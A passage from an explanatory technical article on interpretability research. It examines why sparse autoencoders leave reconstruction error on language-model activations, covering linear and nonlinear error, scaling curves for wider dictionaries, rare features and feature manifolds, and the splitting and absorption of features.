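The researchers take this as a sign that the error contains features. Suppose it consists of two unlearned features with perpendicular directions g₁ and g₂, and that their values are 2 and 3 whenever they are active. The squared length of the error is 4 if only the first is active, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. The dot product of the activation with 2g₁ + 3g₂ equals the squared length in each case, provided the learned features are perpendicular to g₁ and g₂. With many features that overlap slightly and vary in strength, the prediction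 is approximate but should still be good. An error made of patternless variation would be harder to predict this way.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits each error vector into a predicted part, Bx, which Engels and colleagues call the linear error, and a remainder, which they call the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. Because wider dictionaries learn more features, they inferred that the unlearned features are in the linear part. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

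One can always compute the split, but this interpretation assumes that no linear function of the activation can predict any of the introduced error. Engels and colleagues find this reasonable because an SAE is a nonlinear function. If the assumption is false, they will underestimate the introduced error and overestimate the dense structure. For example, it would be false for an SAE that had learned every feature but made every reconstruction 10% too short. The error would be 0.1x, which is a linear function of the activation x and contains no missing features.

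The interpretation can also fail in the other direction, because unlearned features can end up in the nonlinear part. In the example from the first section, a single number x stores two rare features, with positive values for A and negative values for B. Suppose the SAE has a latent for A but none for B. The error is then x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. This error consists entirely of the missing feature B, but if A and B are equally common and equally strong, the best linear prediction explains only about half of it.

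A linear map can separate unlearned features perfectly if they lie in a subspace perpendicular to all the learned ones. This condition can hold at most approximately for the dictionaries in the study. The models have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, and even a small Gemma Scope dictionary has about 16,000 latents, so there is almost certainly no direction perpendicular to all of them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that without such a subspace, the nonlinear error gives only an upper bound on the introduced error.

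To test the method on activations whose composition they knew, they fed an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known latents, back into the SAE. They deleted some latents from the dictionary to imitate unlearned features, added random noise to the inputs to imitate dense structure, and added random noise to the outputs to imitate introduced error. Each estimate closely tracked the noise it was meant to measure, with correlations of 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error, and barely responded to the other kind. These results are reassuring about the method in general, but they can't support the assumption about introduced error, because random noise added to the output is unpredictable from the input by design.

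A second test went worse. Engels and colleagues made artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and imitated an SAE by leaving some directions out. With no noise of either kind, the nonlinear error should have stayed constant as they left out more, but it rose and then fell. So missing features alone can change the amount of nonlinear error. They think the random directions were too unrealistic. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives this some support, because its artificial activations behaved like sums of real latents only when they matched both the sparsity of the real latents and the angles between them. But nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model, so it is hard to say which of the two tests is closer to the real case.

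Engels and colleagues also compared the linear and nonlinear errors by training a new SAE on each. They used a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B whose two errors were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. A language model then wrote a description of each new latent from examples and used it to predict where else the latent would fire. These predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the latents from the linear error.

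Both differences point in the expected direction, but they are small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, with latents that were almost as easy to describe, so the nonlinear error probably has structure. The experiment doesn't show whether that structure comes from features the original SAE didn't learn or from error it introduced. Introduced error would also have structure because it consists of the differences between real features and the original SAE's versions of them, and an SAE trained on those differences might rediscover features already in the original dictionary.

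The length of the nonlinear error was also clearly harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains a smaller proportion of unlearned features. When the researchers added only one of the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, each part reversed a share of the increase in loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The nonlinear error is therefore not harmless, but adding it back would reduce the loss whether it contains information the SAE missed or only corrects the SAE's mistakes.

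Dictionaries trained on other parts of the model can predict some of the error. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for the residual stream one layer earlier and for the attention and MLP outputs that turn it into the stream at layer 20. Their reconstructions predicted 6 to 10% of the total error at layer 20 and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. Circuit researchers could use these predictions to make their error nodes somewhat smaller.

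### Do the errors do unusual damage?

In another test of whether the error is just noise, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more, and Gurnee called their errors "pathological". For the residual stream, the KL divergence was roughly two to four and a half times as high. Rescaling the reconstructions to the length of the original activations didn't help, so shrinkage wasn't the cause.

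The comparison depends on what counts as a random error. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The later layers may hardly respond to directions in which activations vary little. Suppose that only 100 of a model's 1,000 directions affect its output. On average, a random error has a tenth of its squared length in those 100 directions. An error of the same length that lies entirely within them would do far more damage, even if it were random within those directions.

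Later experiments therefore used random errors that resemble differences between activations. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in both Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024). The second paper corrected a flaw in the earlier baseline. Lee (2024) explains that finding the earlier baseline's direction involved subtracting the original activation, so an error in that direction partly erases what the model has computed about the current token. This could make the baseline too damaging and the SAE look better than it should. The new baseline doesn't use the original activation, and the damage from SAE errors no longer looked pathologically high next to it.

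The replies reinterpret Gurnee's measurements without disputing them. Splicing in a reconstruction still does more damage than adding the same amount of evenly spread noise, so the error lies disproportionately in directions the model is sensitive to. Features the SAE failed to learn would lie in such directions, but so would error the SAE introduces, because that error is made of feature directions. Random errors with a realistic distribution do comparable damage, so the amount of damage is not evidence that the SAE leaves out especially important information. All of these comparisons used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

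### Dictionaries trained on medical text

If much of the error consists of unlearned features, a dictionary that covers only one subject should have less error. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from exams. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared them with Gemma Scope's SAEs, which were trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance at every L0, and splicing them in raised the model's loss less.

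A linear function of the activation also predicted the remaining error less well than it did for Gemma Scope, both for the error vector and for its squared length. This suggests that the general dictionaries left out linear structure that a dictionary can learn if it has enough capacity, and some of that structure seems to be about medicine. One of the new latents fires on mentions of infectious mononucleosis and another on taste sensations, while the Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison include one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". These results are good evidence that part of the general dictionaries' error is content they left out.

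But O'Neill and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that domain-specific SAEs of a reasonable size can learn all the features their subject requires. They describe the remaining nonlinear error as smaller, but they also report that the medical SAEs had a higher FVU after adding the linear prediction, and this FVU measures the nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance. Training on one subject therefore seems to remove only linear error. For example, a general dictionary might miss 40% of the variance, of which 25 points are linear and 15 nonlinear, while a medical dictionary misses 22%, of which 4 points are linear and 18 nonlinear. The total error would fall by almost half, but the nonlinear part would grow.

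The format of the data may also have contributed to the improvement. Most of the texts are exam questions with the same layout, and an SAE trained on them can learn that layout along with the medical content.

These gaps extend beyond specialist knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case study by Kissane and colleagues (2024), in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. Someone studying refusals with the first kind of SAE would have had to look for them in the reconstruction error.

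### Traces of fine-tuning documents

Another approach is to look for specific information in the error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) does this for membership inference, which means working out whether a given document was in a model's training data. The researchers took models that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of documents) and split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error. They then trained one detector on each part to recognise the fine-tuning documents.

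In experiments on Pythia models, detectors performed worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and the error contained much of the missing signal. Detectors using the error beat those using the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, across six model families. Vector length, document length and vocabulary didn't account for the result, so it wasn't simply because the SAE made larger errors on some documents. The researchers also shuffled the labels to check that the result wasn't an artefact of the detectors.

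This is the most direct evidence that the error contains specific information about a model. It matters in practice because some privacy and safety methods suppress unwanted behaviour by switching off or adjusting latents. If they leave the error untouched, they may also leave evidence that the model trained on a particular document. It is less clear whether this evidence comes from features without a latent, or from characteristic mistakes the SAE might make on activations that fine-tuning has altered. A successful detector also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information, but this makes little difference for privacy, because an attacker who can read the activations needs only the detector.

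## Whether a larger dictionary closes the gap

If reconstruction error consisted only of unlearned features, a wide enough dictionary would remove it. To estimate how much widening can help, researchers train dictionaries of several widths, fit a curve to their errors, and extend it to widths nobody has trained. The fitted curves level off well above zero. Nobody knows whether real dictionaries would do the same, but there is reason to expect slow progress, because many features may be extremely rare and some may have shapes that use up many latents.

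### What the fitted curves predict

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving. The simplest curve to fit would be a power law, in which every tenfold increase in width removes the same fraction of the error, so that the error approaches zero. A power law plus a constant fitted substantially better. Their formula also takes account of k, the number of active latents. At k = 50 it works out to about

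FVU = 1.68 × n^(−0.181) + 0.19

where n is the width. This gives an FVU of 0.39 at 131,072 latents, 0.27 at 16.8 million (the width of their largest dictionary), and 0.23 at one billion. The last step multiplies the width by 60 and removes only four percentage points.

Allowing more active latents helps somewhat. The constant falls from about 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.18 at k = 128, and the rest of the error also shrinks faster with width. But the formula applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. With k fixed, larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and widening helped them less.

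The researchers hadn't expected a constant, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. Their tentative explanation is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that extra latents help very little with the least structured ones. As an extreme case, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors, which have no sparse structure. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, against about −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, a dictionary 64 times as wide would leave 85% of the original error on the random vectors but only 34% on the real activations. An error component that shrinks as slowly as the random vectors' error is hard to distinguish from a constant over the range of widths that are practical to train.

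Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60. The curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which is roughly the same at every width. If both trends continued, even a very large dictionary would leave some linear error in addition to the nonlinear error. Under their model of activations, the linear error comes from dense structure.

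The level at which such a curve flattens has to be extrapolated, and very different levels can fit the same measurements. The table compares two curves of this form, with coefficients chosen for illustration.

| Latents (n) | 0.19 + 2.7 × n^(−0.32) | 0.10 + 0.74 × n^(−0.132) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.10 |

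The two curves differ by at most about half a percentage point at the first three widths, so ordinary variation between training runs could hide the difference. Yet as the dictionary grows without limit, the unexplained share approaches a value almost twice as large on the first curve as on the second.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They could estimate a constant at only six layers, because the other layers didn't have dictionaries of enough different widths. Training budgets also differed between widths, so some of the flattening could reflect how long the wide dictionaries were trained. They leave open whether any error would remain in the limit of infinite width.

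Mathematically, no constant can hold at every width. With enough latents, a dictionary could have a direction close to every possible activation and reconstruct each activation with a single latent. Gao and colleagues call this result "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Such a dictionary would also be impossibly large. Covering every direction in just 100 dimensions, closely enough to keep the squared error below 10%, would require more than 10^50 latents.

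So the practical questions are how slowly the error falls and whether the added latents match anything in the model. A lower error doesn't show that they do, because the k active latents in a wider dictionary come from a longer list, and which ones are active therefore conveys more information about the activation. Gao and colleagues point out that this makes a lower error easier to achieve and comparisons across widths unfair.

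### Errors on the same tokens

Tokens that are hard for a dictionary with 16,000 latents to reconstruct are mostly still hard for one many times wider. Engels and colleagues tested this on pairs of dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They multiplied the narrower dictionary's squared error on each token by a single number and checked how well the result predicted the wider one's error. The predictions were good for all pairs, although they got worse as the difference in width grew.

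Only the linear part of the error shrinks much as the dictionary gets wider, both on average and on individual tokens. Knowing the length of the nonlinear error also reduced the unexplained variance of the predictions by up to 5%.

Engels and colleagues explain the pattern with their three sources of error. If dense structure and introduced error already make up most of the error at 16,000 latents, and neither depends much on width, then the wider dictionary's error on a token should be a slightly smaller version of the narrower one's. But rare features could produce a similar pattern. A passage about an obscure enzyme might involve several features too rare for any of these dictionaries, while a passage about the weather involves none. Both dictionaries would then reconstruct the enzyme passage less accurately. Some of the agreement may also arise because longer activation vectors leave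 more error in every dictionary.

Whatever explains this result, someone who has only a narrow dictionary can use it to guess which tokens a much larger dictionary will also reconstruct badly.

### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the boroughs when asked, so it clearly has information about the others.

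"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested three dictionaries on categories whose members are easy to list, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. It compared how often each member appears in the training data with whether each dictionary had a latent for it. Common members were much more likely to have one, and wider dictionaries included rarer members. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little below one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

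The rule depends on live latents, so preventing dead ones helps. Gao and colleagues reduced dead latents to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. That dictionary has about 15.6 million live latents. Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary twice as wide, but it has fewer live latents.

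A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Latents for London, local government and a few nearby places might together identify a borough quite well. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't fully reflect the boroughs without their own latents. Their absence is a more serious problem for someone reading a list of latents to see what the model knows, because no entry would have the borough's name.

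In *The dark matter of neural networks?* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn raised the possibility that a model has an enormous number of very rare features that dictionaries fail to find. Their use of "dark matter" is narrower than that of Engels and colleagues, who apply the term to all unexplained variance.

The argument is hard to test because FVU is averaged over tokens, so leaving out a feature that is active once in a billion tokens barely changes a dictionary's score. The omission would be minor if the feature represented an obscure village, but serious if it represented an unusual situation in which the model behaves dangerously. There may also be so many of these rare features that together they contribute a good deal of error. Whether they do depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common features to the rarest, which is the starting point of a mathematical model of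 how dictionaries allocate their latents.

### Feature manifolds

The features described so far are single directions, each absent or present to some degree. A feature manifold is a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface. The standard example is the days of the week, which a model can represent in two dimensions as points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and others (2024) found such circular features in Mistral and Llama models.

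Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worried that feature manifolds could absorb latents that would otherwise represent rare features. For example, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can exactly reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one. But a point halfway between "up" and "right" requires two latents with a value of 0.71 each, so its L1 penalty is proportional to 1.41, while a single latent pointing straight at it would reduce that to 1. Adding latents therefore lowers the loss even when reconstruction is already perfect. In the researchers' experiments, SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs with one latent for each, which the researchers call "tiling" the manifold. The loss kept improving until there were dozens of latents.

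To see what tiling would do to a whole dictionary, the researchers adapted a model of neural network scaling by Ari Brill. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Neither is true of real dictionaries, as they acknowledge, but the assumptions let them split the loss into one term per feature:

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

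Here pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on those tokens. The nᵢ must add up to N, the width of the dictionary. Training then amounts to finding the best way to distribute the N latents among the features.

Suppose first that every feature is discrete, meaning that it has one direction and is either on or off. When a feature is on, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and λ if it has one, where λ is the sparsity penalty. More latents for the same feature don't lower the loss further. If feature i is on with probability pᵢ, giving it a latent lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so a dictionary with N latents does best by giving one to each of the N most common features. Doubling the number of latents then doubles the number of features covered, in order of frequency, which agrees with the tests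 on chemical elements and other categories.

Suppose feature frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)) when features are numbered from most to least common. The features left out are those numbered above N, and their frequencies add up to an amount proportional to N^(−α), so the error from missing features also follows a power law. If α is small, this error falls very slowly. With α = 0.07, ten times as many latents would leave 85% of it. The error from a long tail of rare features could therefore look constant over the widths researchers have tried, even if activations contain no noise.

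Feature manifolds change this policy because a second or a thousandth latent for the same feature can still be worth having. Let every feature's loss fall as n^(−β), so that a small β means tiling goes on being useful for a long time. One more latent for feature i then lowers the total loss by about

βpᵢ × nᵢ^(−(1+β))

In the best allocation, this gain must be the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one to another would lower the loss. It follows that

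nᵢ is proportional to i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α) / (1 + β)

The outcome depends on which of α and β is larger. If α is smaller than β, then γ is below 1 and the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N, as in the discrete case, although some features have several latents.

If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the most common feature takes up about a third of them. The number of features discovered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), here N^0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as wide finds only 25 times as many features. As the dictionary grows, the fraction of latents that correspond to distinct features approaches zero.

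Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and all the others are discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold. A calculation with β = 0.05 gives about the same split. If the manifold's frequency is set to 1, one more latent for it would lower the loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or about 2 in 10 billion. On the same scale, the three-millionth discrete feature has a frequency of (3 million)^(−1.5), also about 2 in 10 billion, so a latent for it would lower the loss by about the same amount.

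We can't tell from loss curves which case applies to real dictionaries, because the loss follows a power law in both. The exponent is −α when feature discovery keeps pace with dictionary size and −β when manifolds take most of the latents. The frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found doesn't distinguish the two cases either. In this model, the frequency of the rarest feature discovered is proportional to N^(−(1+m)), where m is the smaller of α and β. Their threshold of roughly 1/N implies that m is close to zero, but m could be either α or β.

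### Whether real dictionaries tile manifolds

Estimating α and β separately is difficult. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire, and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. Latent frequencies are an unreliable guide to α in any case because, as they point out, latents may not correspond one-to-one with features. They also consider estimating α from the exponents of language-model scaling laws, which would put it at 0.07 or 0.34, but call this highly speculative.

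Estimates of β come from SAEs trained on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with a β of only about 0.05 and was still falling at 10,000 latents. This β is below every proposed value of α, which would mean that dictionaries waste most of their latents.

However, every point on such a surface is the same distance from the centre. In a real model, a feature can be active to different degrees, so its values should vary in length as well as direction. When the researchers let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They think this is probably the best argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice, because earlier work had found such variation in real features.

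A likely reason is that an SAE latent can't easily separate direction from length, because it fires when its dot product with the activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent of length 1 fires on points of length 1 within 26 degrees of it, on points of length 2 within 63 degrees, and never on points of length 0.5. A latent therefore can't pick out a narrow arc for all lengths at once, so narrow latents lose much of their advantage.

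Real dictionaries also show few signs of tiling. If thousands of latents covered a low-dimensional manifold, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers didn't find a large fraction of such latents. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, each of these neighbours was dead. Many of the live latents in this group fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold of characters, and the redundant latents then died because removing them reduced the training penalty.

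This is decent evidence against massive tiling of circles and other simple shapes. It is weaker evidence against tiling of manifolds with many dimensions, because these have room for thousands of latents that aren't close neighbours. An SAE for Inception-v1, an image recognition model, had a meaningful fraction of nearly parallel latents, but these could be simple duplicates, which the L1 penalty hardly discourages. Michaud and colleagues conclude they haven't resolved whether real SAEs scale badly because of manifolds.

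### Curvature and the differences between layers

Zaher and colleagues study geometry at a larger scale. They treat all the activations at a layer as a single manifold and mainly measure its intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying on the manifold. Curvature is how much the manifold bends away from a flat surface near that point.

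The benefit of extra width varies greatly between layers. Five-sixths of the way through the network, the exponent for the Gemma models is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's −0.181 at the same relative depth. The exponent is closer to zero in the middle and final layers, where curvature is high, so extra width helps less there. This is unfortunate for interpretability because researchers often choose middle layers, as Templeton and colleagues did, hoping to find abstract features.

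A single measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so almost anything that changes smoothly with depth could fit well. Zaher and colleagues therefore left blocks of adjacent layers out of the fit, then predicted the exponents for those layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted them with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, better than any function of depth the team tried.

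Curvature may matter because k active latents can only reproduce points in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions. The gap between a curved surface and a flat one touching it grows with distance from the point of contact, and it grows faster when the surface is more curved. Different tokens can use different latents, so a wider dictionary can approximate the curved surface with more and smaller flat pieces. The error would then fall slowly as the dictionary grows, but none of it would be permanent.

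Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in the Gemma models, so the researchers built 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying curvature to separate their effects. They trained TopK dictionaries with 256 to 4,096 latents on each manifold. The dictionaries reconstructed the flat manifolds essentially perfectly. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as latents were added, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, and dimension explained 23%.

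The experiment is good evidence that geometry can slow the fall in error as a dictionary grows, but 4,096 latents is far too few to reveal a permanent floor. The evidence for floors in Gemma is also thin. The researchers could fit a constant at six layers, only three in each model. The constant was higher where dimension and curvature were higher, but three layers fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six.

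### The cost of wide dictionaries

Even if extra width keeps helping, the compute needed soon becomes very large, because a wider dictionary needs more compute per training step and also more steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Total compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so it grows as about n^1.65. A dictionary ten times as wide therefore needs about 45 times the compute.

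Their largest dictionary has 16.8 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Scaling it to one billion latents would take 14 times as many tokens and about 850 times as much compute. The actual requirements would probably be higher, because these figures assume that the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of latents. That can't continue indefinitely, since each latent gets fewer and fewer tokens to learn from. The problem is worse for rare concepts. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the existing dictionary's training data, which isn't much for learning a direction in thousands of dimensions.

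Researchers can stop training a dictionary before it converges and accept a higher error at that width. Templeton and colleagues did this for their largest dictionary, choosing the number of training steps that would minimise the loss for a fixed compute budget. In their tests, the best use of a larger budget was to increase both the width and the number of steps, but the width somewhat faster.

Wide dictionaries also take a lot of memory and compute. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and each latent has that many weights in both the encoder and the decoder. A dictionary with a million latents therefore has about 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model, and it describes the activations at only one of 42 layers. With a billion latents, it would have over 7 trillion parameters.

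This limits what outside researchers can study. In May 2026, Zaher and colleagues still relied on Gemma Scope for their comparison across layers. Gemma Scope includes 312 residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 532 for Gemma 2 9B, but many differ only in L0. Most layers have just two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, also has two widths per layer and only one L0 setting. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries have about a million latents, and for Gemma 2 9B they exist at three layers. By the rule from the tests on chemical elements and cities, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary a thousand times as wide as these.

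## Feature splitting and feature absorption

A dictionary with more latents doesn't necessarily cover more of the model's features. Some of the new latents may be narrower versions of old ones, and an old latent may stop firing in some cases where it should. Neither change has to raise the reconstruction error, so a dictionary can have a very low FVU and still misrepresent which concepts are active.

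### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Suppose a model has a feature for mathematics and narrower features for algebra and geometry. Algebra and geometry are both mathematics, so the mathematics feature is active whenever either narrower feature is. Researchers call this a hierarchy, with mathematics as the parent feature and algebra and geometry as its children.

In feature splitting, a narrow dictionary has one latent for mathematics, while a wider one has separate latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics in general.

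In feature absorption, the wider dictionary still has a latent that looks like a mathematics latent, but it does not fire on algebra. Only the algebra latent fires there, and its direction contains both the mathematics and algebra directions, so the reconstruction is still correct.

Feature hedging happens when the dictionary is too narrow to have an algebra latent. Training then mixes some of the algebra feature into the mathematics latent, because the two features often occur together and the mixture lowers the average reconstruction error. As a result, the reconstruction of a geometry text contains some algebra.

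Bricken and colleagues (2023) described splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "absorption" in *A is for Absorption*, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) introduced "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

### Whether new latents are new features

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) retells the best-known case of splitting, which comes from Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, that latent split into several, including one for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text (plain English characters).

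The ASCII latent looks like a real discovery because it shows that the model's activations distinguish base64-encoded English from a base64-encoded image, though both look like gibberish to a human reader. The latents for digits and letters are less informative, because anyone can see that base64 contains both.

Splitting is often harmless. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and for some purposes two latents are more useful than one. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, the dictionary no longer has a latent for the relevant feature.

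In an extreme case, the extra latents match no structure in the data. Makelov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each. For each activation, they flipped a fair coin, took a fixed vector μ of norm 2 for heads or −μ for tails, and added standard Gaussian noise to every number. The coin flip is the only structure in these data, so the ideal dictionary has two latents, one along μ and one along −μ.

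The researchers compared the best dictionary of this kind with an untrained one of 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same distribution as the data. They tuned only its overall scale. The random dictionary had a lower training loss (squared error plus L1 penalty) at every penalty they considered, up to the point where the ideal latents hardly fired. SAEs trained on these data with many latents also ended up using many of them.

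The random dictionary does better because most of the variance is noise. The squared length of an activation averages 104, and noise contributes 100 of that. The two ideal latents can reconstruct only the part along μ, which accounts for about 5 of the 104. But among 1,000 random directions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a dot product with it of about 3.2. Ignoring the penalty, a latent with that direction can reduce the squared error by about 10.

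A lower loss is therefore poor evidence that new latents correspond to new features. To count a new latent as a discovery, we need other evidence, such as an effect on the model's output that the old latents don't explain. But Makelov and colleagues wanted to show only that such cases exist, and real activations may contain much less noise, so we can't infer from their example how many latents in a published dictionary are spurious.

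Splitting can also use up latents that could have represented rare features. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each active latent, and a dictionary has room for three latents. Features A and B are common and often occur together at the same strengths, while C is rare. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular. The dictionary could have one latent for each feature, or it could have latents for "A alone", "B alone" and "A with B", and none for C. The second option lowers the loss by 0.1 whenever A and B occur together, because one latent fires instead of two, but raises it by 0.9 whenever C occurs. If A and B occur together more than nine times as often as C occurs, the second dictionary has the lower loss. Someone reading its list of latents might mistake "A with B" for a new feature.

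Makelov and colleagues also found that adding latents didn't recover missing features in a real model. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the book to" with the name that appears only once. The researchers trained SAEs on an attention head involved in this task, using sentences with 216 different names. The SAEs often learned a latent for nearly every name in Anna's role, but never for more than 22 of the names in Tom's role. Dictionaries with up to 8,192 latents didn't fix this, although a dictionary the researchers built from labelled examples needed only about 500 entries. The features for Anna's role are somewhat stronger. When the researchers weakened them, the SAEs found fewer of them and more of the features for Tom's role.

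### Why absorption lowers the loss

The following derivation, from Chanin and colleagues, shows that absorption can lower an SAE's loss without changing any reconstruction. Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the mathematics and algebra features. The derivation omits geometry's own feature to keep the arithmetic short. The activation is then f₁ + f₂ on algebra, f₁ on other mathematics, and zero on everything else.

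Let the SAE have two latents, with a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption:

z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · x)

z₂ = ReLU(f₂ · x)

x̂ = z₁f₁ + z₂(f₂ + δf₁)

When δ is 0, each latent reads and writes exactly one feature. As δ grows, the algebra feature suppresses the mathematics latent more, and the algebra latent writes more of the mathematics direction.

On mathematics other than algebra, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. On algebra, z₁ is 1 − δ and z₂ is 1, so the reconstruction is

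(1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂

Both reconstructions are perfect whatever the value of δ. But the sum of the latent values on algebra is 2 − δ, so it falls as absorption increases. If p₁₁ is the probability of algebra and p₁₀ the probability of other mathematics, the expected L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.2, the penalty falls from 0.4 without absorption to 0.3 with full absorption. Training that minimises the loss will therefore push δ towards 1.

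This slightly overstates the benefit for SAEs that fix the length of every direction at 1. With full absorption, the algebra latent's direction is f₁ + f₂, which has length 1.41. These SAEs shorten it to 1, so the latent has to fire at 1.41 to give the same reconstruction. The expected penalty is then 0.34, still below 0.4.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption helps them too, because it frees one of the k active latents to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues trained a variant of the TopK SAE on artificial data with hierarchical features and found clear absorption.

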